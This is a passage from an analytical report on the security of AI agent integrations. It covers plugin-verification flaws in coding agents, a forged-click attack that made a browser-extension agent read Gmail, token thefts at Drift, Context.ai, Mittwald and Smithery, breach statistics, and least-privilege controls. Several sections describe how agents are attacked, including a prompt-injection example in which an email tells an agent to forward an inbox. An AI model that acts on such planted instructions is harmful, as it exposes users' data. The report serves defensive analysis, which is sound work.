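| Codex (OpenAI) | Fixed in version 0.146.0; AIR verified it in August | A listed change to verify plugin versions |
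| GitHub Copilot (Microsoft) | No fix reported | No relevant change found |
| Gemini CLI (Google) | No fix planned, because Google is retiring it | Most consumer users moved to a replacement in June |

OpenAI's published change is the best independent evidence that the flaw was real. Constantin (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, gives the same account of the four vendors' responses but relies on AIR for the technical findings. Anthropic's release notes did not mention the flaw, so a company that uses them to decide which updates are urgent would have had no reason to hurry. Digital Matters also found no entry for the flaw in the standard public catalog of vulnerabilities, which many companies use for the same purpose.

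AIR described a flaw and reported no attacks that used it. The danger again comes from code that runs with the user's rights. Here, though, the coding agents had weaker protection than some ordinary software. Established package managers such as npm can compare a download with a recorded fingerprint and reject it if the two differ, and the agents essentially lacked this check.

### A forged click in the browser

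In July 2026, the security company Manifold found that an add-on could exploit an agent without being one of its integrations. Claude for Chrome, a browser extension that lets Anthropic's model read and act on web pages, has nine built-in tasks that start when the user clicks on them. According to *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026), the extension didn't check whether a click came from a person, so any other extension in the same browser could forge one. Claude would then read the user's Gmail, Google Docs or calendar as if the user had asked.

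Manifold rated the flaw high severity by default, and critical if the user turned on the mode in which Claude acts without asking, because Claude then does the reading silently. The attacker could choose only from the nine tasks and would still need a way to collect whatever Claude read.

The other extension might do something as minor as changing a page's colors. Browsers limit which sites an extension may read, so one without permission for Gmail normally couldn't open the user's messages, but it could forge a click to use Claude's permission instead. This attack used neither planted instructions nor malicious code with direct access to the mail.

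That makes it a purer example of the confused deputy than most attacks on agents. Like Tymshare's compiler, Claude correctly carried out a task that its developers had written. The mistake was to accept the request without checking who had made it. Unlike the mail-copying server or the malicious calculator, this attack needed the agent, because the agent held the only permission the attacker lacked. Checking that the click was genuine would have prevented the attack, but better resistance to planted text would not have.

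## Breaches through an integration's stolen access tokens

The forged click worked only because Claude already had access to the victim's mail. An attacker with a stolen access token doesn't need an agent, so approval prompts and a model's resistance to planted instructions offer no protection.

Attackers have used stolen access tokens against real victims, whereas most of the planted-text cases were researchers' demonstrations. Between August 2025 and November 2026, such tokens led to breaches through a sales chat agent, an AI office assistant and a web host's official tool server.

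### Why a stolen token works

Integrations usually get their tokens for another company's service through OAuth, the sign-in standard that MCP also uses. The user signs in to the service, with a password and perhaps a code from their phone, and approves a list of permissions. The service then issues an access token, which the integration attaches to its requests. This token often expires within hours, but the service can also issue a refresh token, which lasts much longer and lets the integration get new access tokens without asking the user again. The integration stores both tokens on its own servers so that it can call the service later (Agarwal, 2026, *What the Vercel / Context.ai Incident Means for You*).

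The service can check the password and the code only at the start, because an integration may need to update sales records overnight, when its owner isn't available to enter a code. Cyberdine Systems' *Mittwald gehackt*, published by a Swiss web host, describes a token as a login that has already happened. After the initial login, the service checks that the token is valid and covers the request, and a stolen copy passes both checks.

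Session tokens, which keep a user signed in to a website, have the same weakness. *MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach* (David, 2026) points out that a second factor protects the login but not the session that follows.

According to Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026), OAuth tokens survive password changes, and companies rarely review them after the first approval. Somebody has to revoke a stolen token itself, which they will only think of doing if they know or suspect that it has been stolen.

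A thief who takes a token from one person's computer usually gets into one account. A supplier that runs an integration for hundreds of companies has to store tokens for all of them, so a single break-in can give a thief access to hundreds of accounts. The customers can't do much to prevent this because they don't control the security of the supplier's servers.

Attackers go after such collections of keys whether or not agents are involved. Löw (2026) reports in *Zeabur stellt Betrieb nach zwei Datenlecks ein* that the hosting platform Zeabur was closing down in October after two data leaks. Attackers had read 3.2 million of its customers' environment variables, the settings where developers often keep passwords and keys.

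### A sales chat agent and 700 Salesforce customers

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. The Record explains that companies usually link it to other systems, including Salesforce, where many keep their customer records. The software company Salesloft bought Drift in 2024.

The attackers first got into Salesloft's GitHub account. They had access from March to June 2025, and used it to download code, add a guest user and set up automated workflows. They also explored the systems behind Salesloft and Drift. They then got into Drift's Amazon Web Services cloud account and took the tokens for customers' integrations. SecurityWeek attributes these findings to Mandiant, the Google-owned firm that investigated the breach.

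*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the thefts from customers began on August 8 and continued until at least August 18. The attackers exported large amounts of Salesforce data, including customer accounts, sales prospects and support cases. A Google analyst quoted in CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree* said that one token stolen from Salesloft had let the attackers reach the tokens of any organization linked to Drift. They automated the thefts with a program and seem to have targeted any company with such a link.

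Google's researchers believe the attackers mainly wanted more credentials. After copying the data, the attackers searched it for passwords, AWS keys and tokens for Snowflake, the data warehouse. People who ask for technical help sometimes include a password or key in the request, so stolen support cases can help attackers move laterally into much more valuable systems. It is unclear how far the attackers got with what they found, but by late August Mandiant had seen no further use of the stolen credentials in its investigations.

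On August 20, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's Salesforce tokens, and the attacks stopped. Salesloft said at first that the campaign had not affected customers without a Salesforce link. But on August 28 Google reported that the attackers had also taken tokens for Drift's email integration, and had used them on August 9 to read mail in a very small number of Google accounts. Google then advised Drift's customers to treat every token connected to the product as potentially stolen.

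Each email token gave access only to an account that someone had linked to Drift, not to colleagues' mail in the same company. The Salesforce tokens seem to have given much broader access, since the attackers could export whole categories of records.

Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations. The Hacker News (2025) counted 22 companies that had confirmed an impact by September, and Salesforce spoke of a "small number of customers". The true figure is probably between 22 and 700. A link to Drift doesn't prove that the attackers took a company's data, but companies have little reason to announce a breach if they don't have to.

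### One employee's office assistant

In June 2025, Context.ai released its AI Office Suite, in which agents helped users make presentations, documents and spreadsheets. An optional feature let the agents act in the user's other applications. Individuals could sign up without going through their employer. Vercel, which hosts websites for companies, was not a Context.ai customer, but at least one of its employees signed up with a work account.

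The table combines Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026), Vercel's incident bulletin (2026) and Trend Micro's timeline. Trend Micro, which sells security products, corrected the first version of its timeline, which had dated the start of the intrusion to June 2024 and overstated how many customers the intrusion exposed.

| Date | What happened | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| About February 2026 | Password-stealing malware infected a Context.ai employee's computer, reportedly after the employee downloaded cheats for the game Roblox | Trend Micro, citing other researchers |
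| March | An attacker entered Context.ai's AWS account and took users' tokens | Context.ai, which calls the theft of tokens likely |
| March | The attacker used a token to get into a Vercel employee's Google account | Both companies; the month comes from Trend Micro |
| March to April | The attacker moved into Vercel's systems and read customers' environment variables | Vercel; the months come from Trend Micro |
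| April 10 | OpenAI warned a Vercel customer of a leaked key that the customer said existed only at Vercel | One customer's public account |
| April 19 | Vercel and Context.ai published statements | Both companies |
| October 16 | Vercel closed the incident | Vercel |

Context.ai had detected the intrusion in March. It hired investigators, told one customer and shut down the product, but apparently did not realize that the attacker had taken its users' tokens. It learned this in April from Vercel's information and its own further investigation. Shutting down the product's servers was not enough to protect those users, because the copied tokens could still work.

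According to Context.ai's statement, the Vercel employee had granted "Allow All" permissions, and Vercel's own settings appear to have let one person give an outside app such broad access to the company's Google Workspace (Google's office software for organizations). Vercel's bulletin emphasizes that the incident began at "a small, third-party AI tool". Each company had a reason to draw attention to the other's mistake, but the two accounts are compatible, because the breach depended on both the theft of the token and the broad access it gave.

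The attacker took over the employee's Google account and used it to get into the employee's Vercel account, then reached Vercel's internal systems. Vercel hadn't explained exactly how the attacker did this when Trend Micro last updated its analysis in April. Trend Micro suggests the attacker might have used a shared sign-in, keys found in email or documents, or another connected tool.

Vercel lets customers mark an environment variable as "sensitive", after which nobody can read its value back. The attacker listed and decrypted variables without that mark. Borecraft (2026) reports that Vercel found no evidence that anyone had accessed the sensitive ones. Vercel also checked with GitHub, Microsoft, npm and the security company Socket, and confirmed that the attacker had not altered any of the packages it publishes on npm. Many developers build websites with these packages, so a malicious version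 could have spread much further than the stolen keys.

The label "non-sensitive" is misleading for the data the attacker read, because the "sensitive" mark was off by default and the category included anything a customer had not thought to mark. Vercel advised customers to replace unmarked passwords, database credentials and signing keys first. It described the affected customers only as a "limited subset" and later added a small number of accounts. Someone using the name of the criminal group ShinyHunters offered to sell what they claimed was Vercel's data. Known members of the group denied involvement, and Trend Micro treats the seller's claims as unverified.

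### Mittwald's official tool server

Mittwald is a German web host whose customers are mainly agencies that run websites for other businesses. Its official tool server let customers manage their hosting accounts through an AI assistant. According to Mittwald's developer documentation, the server ran each account-management command with the user's own access token. It therefore had to handle working tokens for everyone who used it.

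David gives a day-by-day account based on the company's statements. The attacker first tested a flaw in the server on October 21, 2026, while many IT departments were busy with a serious flaw in the programming language PHP. From October 23 they registered test accounts and behaved much like an ordinary customer. On October 27 they registered another account and exploited the flaw five minutes later, which gave them access to other customers' session tokens. Mittwald noticed unusual behavior on November 4 and turned off the server. The next day it blocked the projects that showed traces of the attacker and closed the control panel to everyone. It reopened the panel on November 7.

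Each token gave the attacker its owner's full rights in the control panel, although the attacker got no passwords. Mittwald counted 56 compromised customer projects. According to Cyberdine Systems, a Mittwald competitor, some showed signs that the attacker had retrieved files, databases or mailboxes.

Only customers who had connected an assistant had tokens stolen. But an agency's token gave access to every project the agency could manage, including those it ran for clients, so some of the businesses behind the 56 projects had probably never heard of the tool server.

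KIberblick's *Mittwald* (2026) reports that a second attack followed in the night before November 12, through a flaw in Mittwald's company website. Mittwald took the site offline and again closed the control panel as a precaution, but said it had found no unauthorized access to its internal systems. The website and control panel were back by the afternoon of November 13, while the tool server stayed offline.

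Mittwald promised a detailed account of the first attack for the week of November 9, but had not published it by November 13 and does not appear to have done so since. The most important missing detail is where the flaw was. Martin (2026) writes in *Alleged AI-aided cyberattack exploits assistant interface to breach German web host* that it is unclear whether the flaw was in Mittwald's own code or in open-source MCP software. If it was in the open-source software, other companies' servers may have had the same flaw.

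Mittwald's managing director believes the attacker used AI tools, because the logs show only seconds between some steps that would take a person much longer. Vercel's chief executive also suspected that its attacker used AI, because the attacker moved quickly. Ordinary scripts are fast too, so speed alone is weak evidence, and Mittwald offered no other evidence. Whether the attacker used AI matters little for the customers, because a slower attacker could have used their tokens just as well.

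### Thousands of tool servers behind one key

A flaw at Smithery could have exposed many more keys than the one at Mittwald. Smithery, one of the marketplaces that listed Song and colleagues' suspicious weather server, also hosts tool servers for people who don't want to run their own.

In June 2025, researchers at GitGuardian, which sells software for finding leaked keys, discovered a mistake in how Smithery built the servers that developers submitted. The mistake exposed one of Smithery's administrative keys. That key should only have given access to a store of software images, but it also let its holder run code on more than 3,000 hosted applications, most of them tool servers. As a demonstration, the researchers examined one server's traffic and found a customer's key for a web search service.

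GitGuardian reported the flaw on June 13. Smithery replaced the key the next day and finished its fix on June 15. GitGuardian found no evidence that anyone had abused the flaw, so Smithery's customers probably lost nothing.

An attacker who had found it first could have used all three routes to an agent's other systems: collecting customers' keys, changing the servers' code, and having the servers return planted instructions to any agent that called them. Users who had chosen an honest developer's server would have been no safer, because every server depended on the same host. If the administrative key had given narrower access, a single malicious submission to Smithery could have done much less damage.

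GitGuardian also notes that most tool servers use fixed, long-lived keys instead of OAuth. Such keys are harder to restrict, and a thief can use them for longer. OAuth doesn't prevent theft, as the Drift breach showed, but short-lived tokens with narrow scopes can reduce the damage.

### How minor the integrations were

| Integration | What users would lose without it | What the stolen tokens opened | Was it minor? |
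| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drift | A website's chat agent and the sales leads it found | Salesforce records and a few mailboxes | For most customers, probably |
| Context.ai's Office Suite | An assistant for making documents | An employee's work Google account | Yes, for Vercel |
| Mittwald's tool server | One way of managing hosting | Every project the user could manage | Official, but perhaps dispensable |

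The Office Suite is the clearest case of a minor integration. Context.ai shut it down in March, and nothing in Vercel's account suggests that the shutdown disrupted anyone's work. It was so minor that it may not have counted as a supplier at all. Forrester's *Not A Vendor, Still A Breach* argues that the attackers exploited a "definition gap" rather than a failure in purchasing. A company can review every product it buys and still miss a free one that an employee signs up for.

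Drift is harder to classify. A sales team that finds many of its customers through website chat would notice if it disappeared. But most companies could keep selling without it for a few weeks, and very few would have considered it as important as the customer database it was linked to. Like the office assistant, it had much more authority than its importance to the business would suggest.

Both cases support premise 1, that people neglect integrations they hardly need, but in an unexpected way. Drift was a commercial product whose maker had every reason to protect it, and Salesloft said that the campaign did not result from a weakness in Drift itself. The attackers got in through Salesloft's GitHub account and Drift's cloud account. The customers, however, had neglected the access they had granted. Someone who stops thinking about an integration also stops asking whether it still needs to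 read the whole database. Cyberdine Systems regards connections that people tried once and then forgot as the most dangerous kind.

Mittwald's server doesn't fit the claim so well, because it was the host's official administration tool and had wide authority by design. Customers would hardly have distrusted it first. This supports the earlier point that official servers have flaws too. However, the company has kept the server offline and refers customers to its command-line tool instead. Customers' websites also stayed online when Mittwald turned the server off, although the company then blocked some of them because of the attack. The server may therefore have been a convenience after all, and some customers had given an assistant control of their hosting to use it.

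### Are these failures of AI agents?

There is a good case that these breaches have little to do with agents. Arcade, which sells security for agents, says the Vercel breach followed a decades-old pattern, in which an outside app stores long-lived tokens with broad access and an intruder uses them to reach every connected customer. It points out that the attack involved no planted instructions and no flaw in a language model or in MCP. The security chief of another vendor, AppOmni, told CyberScoop something similar about the Drift breach, calling links between cloud services a long-known blind spot in most companies.

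The argument is strongest for Drift. Its use of AI doesn't explain the breach, although headlines described it as an AI product. A chat widget with fixed, scripted replies could have been linked to Salesforce in the same way, and its maker would have stored the same tokens.

The argument is only partly convincing in the case of Context.ai. A program with a fixed job, such as adding meetings to a calendar, needs a short and predictable list of permissions. An agent meant to do whatever its user asks may need access to anything the user might mention, which makes "Allow All" tempting for both the developer and the user. But people also give ordinary apps more access than the apps need, and nobody outside the two companies knows whether the Office Suite's agents ever used most of the access this employee granted.

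Mittwald built its tool server specifically for AI assistants, so this way in would not have existed without them. But the second attack came through an ordinary website. A web host has many programs that handle customers' logins, and any of them can have a flaw.

The usual reply to the objection is that agents make an old problem larger, because people connect more services to them and give them wider permissions. IT Brief Australia reports this view from security researchers, who warn that connections to AI tools often persist where central security teams can't see them. The worry is reasonable, but some of the people who express it sell products that find such connections.

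Evidence that agents increase the number of links is easier to find than evidence that they widen the scopes. Trend Micro's *Cloud ist das neue Schlachtfeld für MCP-Sicherheit* found that the number of exposed MCP servers had almost tripled within a few months. Downloads of the MCP developer kits have also risen quickly. But neither figure is a count of tokens, and an exposed server may hold none. The number of stored tokens has probably grown too, but these figures don't show by how much.

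Adding integrations would increase the risk even if each one were ordinary. Suppose, for illustration, that each supplier has a 1% chance each year of losing its customers' tokens, and that these losses are independent. A company with 10 suppliers would then have a 9.6% chance of at least one loss in a year. Doubling the suppliers to 20 would nearly double that chance, to 18.2%. Keeping the integrations in separate agents would not reduce this risk, because a supplier can lose tokens without any agent passing text from one integration to another.

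The claim that agents get broader access than the software they replace is plausible but largely untested. The evidence is mostly the Context.ai case and the reasoning behind it. A proper test would compare the permissions that AI products and other apps request from the same kind of account, then check how many of those permissions they use. Google and Microsoft could do this across many companies, since their systems issue the tokens and receive the requests, but neither seems to have published such a comparison. A single company could at least compare the apps its own employees have approved.

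## Whether minor integrations are the weakest way in

The thieves who stole Drift's tokens could have tried to reach the same customer records in other ways, such as phoning a sales manager and pretending to be the help desk. Premise 4 is that those other ways are harder. Whether that is true depends on what "weakest" means.

| Meaning of "weakest" | What it implies about minor integrations | Evidence it would need |
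| --- | --- | --- |
| Most often used | More breaches start there than anywhere else | Breach records that name the first system entered and how much its owner depended on it |
| Cheapest to attack | A successful attack costs less there | Hours, money and failure rates for several ways into the same targets |
| Least watched | Owners notice misuse there last, or never | Detection times, and the share of each kind of system that somebody monitors |
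| Greatest reach for the effort | An attacker gets more there for each hour spent | What attackers spent and what they reached, including in failed attempts |

A way in can be weak in one sense and strong in another. For example, nobody may be watching a forgotten integration, but criminals may rarely attack it because they don't know who has it installed.

### Cost, attention and reach

The average effort needed for a successful attack is the effort of one attempt divided by its chance of success. Croce and South built their weather server in under two hours, but a criminal would also have to persuade people to install it, and only some of those people would have connected a bank account. If one in fifty had done so, the attacker would need about fifty installations for each account reached.

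Other ways in have become easier too. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) cites an earlier finding that generative AI cut the time needed to write a convincing phishing email from 16 hours to five minutes. Security Point Break's *The 5 Biggest Shifts in Verizon’s 2026 DBIR* (2026) describes how criminals can also buy access to a company that someone else has already broken into. Researchers could compare costs fairly by giving several teams of testers the same budget and target companies, and assigning each team a different way in. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

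Minor integrations have a better claim to being the weakest way in if "weakest" means least watched. Verizon, a telecommunications company that also sells security services, publishes a yearly analysis of breaches. *Reading the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, by the security practitioner jcmunera (2026), reports that at the average company in Verizon's data, more than 15% of users had unauthorized AI extensions in their browsers. These extensions can't have been completely invisible, though, since someone was able to count them.

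Companies also pay little attention to the accounts and keys that programs use. *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), by the law firm Baker Donelson, reports that 46% of organizations secure such accounts in their AI workflows. Of those, 36% monitor how the accounts behave, or about one in six of all organizations. But showing that integrations are the least watched would require the same figures for mail systems and databases.

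Detection times provide a rough comparison. In IBM's 2025 edition, organizations took an average of 196 days to identify a breach that came through a supplier, compared with 192 for phishing and 180 for an exploited software flaw. The differences are small, and the supplier category covers far more than integrations. Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026) reports that in the 2026 edition, breaches in which someone copied data onto removable media such as thumb drives lasted longest. They took 258 days to identify and contain, compared with an overall average of 247.

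Drift is the best example of how one integration can expose many companies. About five months after the attackers entered Salesloft's GitHub account, they could take data from hundreds of companies, because one supplier held tokens for all its customers. A hijacked weather tool on a single laptop reaches only one person's accounts. Reports of breaches also leave out any attackers who spent five months on a supplier and got nothing.

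IBM's 2025 edition reports that 60% of AI incidents involving compromised apps, APIs (interfaces through which one program uses another) or plug-ins led to "broad data compromise". The accompanying chart, which covers AI incidents of every kind, gives 31% for unauthorized access to sensitive data and 29% for loss of data integrity. The 60% is probably the sum of those two figures, which would mean it double-counts any organization that suffered both.

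### What IBM's 27% measures

The 2026 edition seems to provide the strongest statistic in favor of premise 4. It covers breaches at 602 organizations between March 2025 and February 2026. The Ponemon Institute, a research company, carried out the study, and IBM, which sells security products, sponsored and analyzed it. More than 20% of the organizations reported a breach aimed at their AI models or applications. IBM (2026) names compromised APIs, applications or plug-ins as a cause in 27% of these cases, and misconfigured cloud services also account for 27%. IBM presents the finding under the heading "AI's Weakest Link", although these two causes tie for first place.

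The 27% is a share of the AI incidents, which Baker Donelson puts at 21% of all the breaches. About 126 organizations therefore had an AI incident, and an API, application or plug-in was a cause in about 34 of them, less than 6% of the organizations in the study. Security Management reports that attackers used voice and text-message phishing in 17% of attacks. Even if all 34 cases had started with a minor integration, this kind of phishing would have been about three times as common.

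The comparison may understate the role of integrations, because IBM could have classed a case like Drift as an ordinary supplier breach rather than an attack on AI. But the 27% also includes much that doesn't involve minor integrations. An essential payments API falls into the same category as an abandoned plug-in. IBM doesn't record how important the compromised software was to its owner, so its figure can't show whether minor integrations did worse than major ones. Attacks on AI models also don't necessarily involve agents. One common type in the 2025 edition was model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs training data from a model's answers.

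The two causes with 27% each may also overlap. In 2025 the question about causes allowed more than one answer, and the five published shares added up to 107%. IBM didn't say in its 2026 announcement whether multiple answers were still allowed. If they were, a single breach could be counted under both compromised plug-ins and badly configured cloud accounts, so adding the two figures to get 54% would be wrong.

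IBM found that 92% of the organizations with an AI incident lacked proper access controls for AI. Such controls are uncommon everywhere, so this figure alone doesn't show that lacking them causes incidents. According to IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026), only 40% of all the organizations studied used access controls on AI models and data. If the two questions measured the same thing, about half of the organizations without an AI incident lacked controls too. That gap is still large, and weak controls probably make such incidents more likely. But people may also judge their controls more harshly after an attacker has got past them.

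All these figures come from organizations that had already suffered a breach, so they can't be used to estimate the risk for companies in general. IBM warned in 2025 that the sample was not scientific and probably leaned toward organizations with more mature security programs, and that margins of error don't apply. The study also leaves out very small and very large breaches, and the 2026 cases ranged from 2,590 to 115,380 records.

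### Why IBM and Verizon rank the ways in differently

Phishing leads IBM's broader ranking, which covers breaches of every kind. Underhill (2026), in *IBM 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report*, says phishing has ranked first for four years in a row. That must be a mistake, because IBM's 2025 edition reports that phishing had just overtaken stolen credentials.

In Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, attackers most often got in through software flaws, which account for 31% of initial access. Phishing accounts for 16%, credential abuse for 13%, and pretexting for 6%. Pretexting means winning someone's trust with an invented story, often by phone. Verizon used to count some pretexting cases as credential abuse, so Security Point Break cautions that part of the fall in credential abuse comes from the new way of counting.

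| | IBM, 2026 edition | Verizon, 2026 edition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source of the data | Accounts from 602 breached organizations | Records of over 22,000 breaches from almost a hundred contributors |
| Period | March 2025 to February 2026 | November 2024 to October 2025 |
| What counts as a breach | Data "potentially put at risk", by the 2025 definition | Confirmed disclosure of data |
| Accidents and insider misuse | In the ranking, at least in 2025 | Left out of the ranking |
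| Most common way in | Phishing | Software flaws |

Although the two studies rank phishing differently, IBM's 2025 edition and Verizon both put it at 16% of breaches. They differ mainly on software flaws, which can't have exceeded 16% in IBM's 2025 ranking because phishing came first.

Much of that difference probably comes from who supplied the data. Verizon's contributors include incident response firms, insurers and police forces, and ransomware appears in 48% of its breaches. Ransomware gangs often exploit the same flaw at many companies, and each victim adds a case. IBM relies on what managers and technical staff report about one breach at each organization. IBM's ranking also includes accidents, so every kind of attack gets a smaller share than it would in Verizon's.

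Verizon also found that third parties were involved in 48% of breaches, up from 30% a year earlier. This figure overlaps with the others because it is based on who was involved rather than how the attacker got in. It includes breaches through a flaw in a supplier's product, breaches of a supplier that stores the victim's data and breaches through a supplier connected to the victim's systems. A breach through an unpatched firewall could therefore count toward both the 31% and the 48%. jcmunera notes that Verizon places Drift in two of these groups, because the attackers used Drift's connection to take data that Salesforce stored.

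Neither study has a category for integrations. In a ranking like Verizon's, a flaw in a tool server would probably count as a software flaw and a stolen token as credential abuse. Positive Technologies' *Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) reports that attackers used stolen credentials at some stage in 36% of breaches, nearly three times the share of breaches that began with stolen credentials. Some of those credentials may have come from integrations.

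The data are also old for a fast-changing subject. The Drift breach happened during the period Verizon studied, but the breaches at Vercel and Mittwald happened after both studies' periods ended. If "weakest" means most often used, the available statistics suggest that software flaws and deception are weaker points than integrations. Integrations' share could still be growing, however, and the statistics don't count minor ones separately.

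### Twenty small risks and one larger one

Minor integrations could be the most likely way in as a group even if each one is fairly safe. Suppose a company has 20 of them, each with a 1% chance of being compromised in a year, and one core system with a 5% chance. (These numbers are invented, because nobody knows the real ones.) Each integration is one-fifth as likely to be compromised as the core system, but the chance that at least one of the 20 is compromised is about 18% if the risks are independent.

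If each of the 20 integrations has a 1% risk of compromise and they fail independently, the chance that an attacker compromises at least one is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. That is more than three times the core system's risk. The integrations together are therefore the most likely way in, although no single one is the weakest point.

Under these assumptions, removing ten integrations would reduce the company's overall risk more than making the core system perfectly safe, but this result depends heavily on the assumptions.

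| Assumption about the 20 integrations | Yearly chance that at least one gives an attacker a useful way in |
| --- | --- |
| All fail independently, and all lead to something valuable | 18.2% |
| Ten share a host and fail together, and the rest fail independently | 10.5% |
| All share a host and fail together | 1.0% |
| All fail independently, but only four lead to anything valuable | 3.9% |
| All fail independently, and each compromise has a one-in-four chance of leading to something valuable | 4.9% |

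The integrations' failures are probably not independent, because many integrations share a host, a software library or a directory. GitGuardian found that one key at Smithery could have opened more than 3,000 applications, so a single failure can affect many integrations. When failures are shared, the company is less likely to suffer any compromise in a given year, but a compromise is much worse when it happens. In the third row, the average number of compromised integrations is the same as in the first, 0.2 a year, but all 20 are compromised at once.

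The number of integrations that lead to anything valuable matters just as much. If only four do, an attacker is less likely to reach it through them than through the core system. If failures are independent, at least six must lead to something valuable before the integrations become the likelier route.

The route also affects how often a compromise lets an attacker get further. If all 20 integrations could only plant text, and the model followed the planted instructions in one compromise out of a hundred, the group's yearly risk would be about 0.2%.

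Comparing 20 minor integrations with a single core system is also slightly unfair, because companies usually have several core systems. Four core systems with a 5% risk each would have a combined risk of 18.5%, about the same as the 20 integrations. Applying this argument to a real company requires counting both groups.

### Three rival diagnoses

Even if attackers get in through integrations, the real weakness could be somewhere else. There are three serious alternatives.

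The first diagnosis is that the weakness lies in the model. If a model can't reliably distinguish instructions from data, every source of text is a possible way in, and removing the minor integrations would still leave the mailbox open to attack. A model that always made the distinction correctly would stop planted-text attacks from every source. This diagnosis fits EchoLeak, ShadowLeak and the GitHub demonstration better than premise 4 does.

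But it can't explain the thefts of tokens from Drift, Context.ai and Mittwald, which didn't require a model to follow planted instructions. In IBM's 2025 edition, organizations named prompt injection as a cause in 17% of AI incidents and supply-chain compromise in 30%. The 17% is only about 13 organizations, and victims may not recognize planted text as the cause, so the figure is weak evidence that prompt injection matters less.

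Others blame excessive permissions. On this view, attackers will always get in somewhere, and the damage depends on what they can do next. A Drift token that could only add new sales leads would have been nearly useless to the thieves. Context.ai's "Allow All" token would have been dangerous for almost any supplier to hold. By this account, minor integrations seem threatening because they have broad access. Few people would worry about the office assistant if it could open only the document in front of the user.

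Third parties took nearly eight months to fix half of the weak passwords and excessive permissions found in their cloud accounts, according to Verizon data reported in Expert Insights' *Supply Chain Breaches Surge 60% To Hit Half Of All Incidents* (2026). Verizon recommends starting with sign-in and permissions, particularly for accounts that programs use. But premise 4 is about how attackers get in, and permissions mainly affect how far they get afterward.

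The oldest diagnosis, and the one with the most data behind it, is that attackers get in through unpatched software and deceived staff, as they did before agents existed. Verizon found that organizations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on the US government's list of those known to be under attack, down from 38% a year earlier, and that the median time for a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. People's mistakes or responses to deception played a part in 62% of breaches. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) notes that these data predate the recent surge in AI-assisted searches for software flaws, so unpatched software may be an even bigger problem now.

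These older weaknesses also account for some of the integration breaches. The Context.ai theft reportedly began with malware on an employee's computer, and Mittwald's attacker exploited a software flaw. For the suppliers, these were familiar kinds of break-in, and the integration only determined who else was harmed. But Vercel could have patched all its own servers and still lost its customers' keys. The infected computer at Context.ai doesn't by itself explain why an office assistant that Vercel had never bought could give an attacker access to those keys.

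### Observations that would tell them apart

The diagnoses are compatible, since one breach can involve a deceived employee, an overly broad token and a model that follows malicious instructions. But they predict different results when a company changes only one of these factors.

| Change | Explanation it tests | Expected result if that explanation is right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Remove minor integrations but keep mail and code hosting | Minor integrations are the weakest way in | Far fewer break-ins |
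| Switch to a model that resists planted text better | The model is the main weakness | Far fewer harmful tool calls, but as many token thefts |
| Narrow the permissions of every token | Permissions are too broad | About as many break-ins, but much smaller losses |
| Patch faster and adopt phishing-resistant sign-in, at suppliers too | Unpatched software and deceived staff | Fewer break-ins of most kinds, including token thefts |

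A large company could try this by introducing each change in some departments before others and comparing the results. Serious breaches are rare, so it would probably have to count smaller events, such as blocked tool calls and access tokens used from unfamiliar addresses. It would also need to choose which minor integrations to remove without regard to their permissions, because if it removed only those with broad access, a drop in incidents could equally mean that broad permissions were the problem.

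Improvements in models have already provided a crude version of the second test. Models became considerably more resistant to planted text between late 2025 and September 2026, yet attackers still took tokens from Context.ai in March and Mittwald in October. This is to be expected if token theft is a separate problem. Nobody has a good count of attacks through planted text, so it's unclear whether they became rarer over the same period.

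Better breach records would help more than another survey of managers. For each case, investigators could record the first system the attacker entered, whether a model made the harmful call, what the stolen token permitted, and whether the owner would have noticed if the integration were removed. Verizon's contributors already provide some of this information in a common format. Only the last item, which would be new, could show whether *minor* integrations are a special problem.

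## Limiting what each integration may do

An attacker who steals an access token gets only the access it grants, so owners can limit the damage in advance without knowing how the attacker will get in. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists least privilege among eight design principles for protecting stored data, and says that every program and user should work with the smallest set of privileges needed for the job. This limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves fewer programs to check when someone suspects misuse.

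The principle is easier to apply to a payroll program than to an agent. The payroll program does the same job every month, so its developer can list the files it needs. An agent's job depends on the user's next message, and sometimes on what the agent finds while working.

*Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has sent by email. At first the agent only needs to find that email. But the list asks for a summary of the user's recent mail to be posted to Slack, so the agent now needs to read other emails and post to Slack. One of those emails contains planted instructions to forward the inbox to a stranger. The legitimate need for more access and the attacker's request both arrive as text in a tool result.

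Companies typically give a business agent a fixed set of credentials in advance, covering every tool its role might need, according to Noyan in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*. Agents also don't reliably choose the least powerful tool that will do the job. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents picked a more powerful tool than necessary in over 30% of cases.

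### Seven controls on authority

Most available controls limit what an integration's code and tokens can do directly. One of them is package signing, which adds a digital signature that only someone with the publisher's private key could have produced.

| Control | Route it narrows | What it can stop | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Narrow scope | Stolen tokens, planted text | A calendar token that also opens the mailbox | Misuse within the scope, such as copying the whole calendar |
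| Token tied to one user and one service | Stolen tokens | A weather server using its token at the mail service | A thief using a mail token at the mail service |
| Short lifetime | Stolen tokens | Use of a token copied weeks ago | Immediate use, or theft of the refresh token |
| Isolation of a local server | Malicious code | A weather tool that reads the user's other keys | Planted text in the weather tool's results |
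| Approved list | Malicious code | An impostor with a familiar name | A hijacked update to an approved server |
| Signing | Malicious code | A package altered by someone without the publisher's key | A dishonest publisher, or a stolen key |
| Version pinning | Malicious code | A harmful update | Harmful code or flaws in the pinned version |

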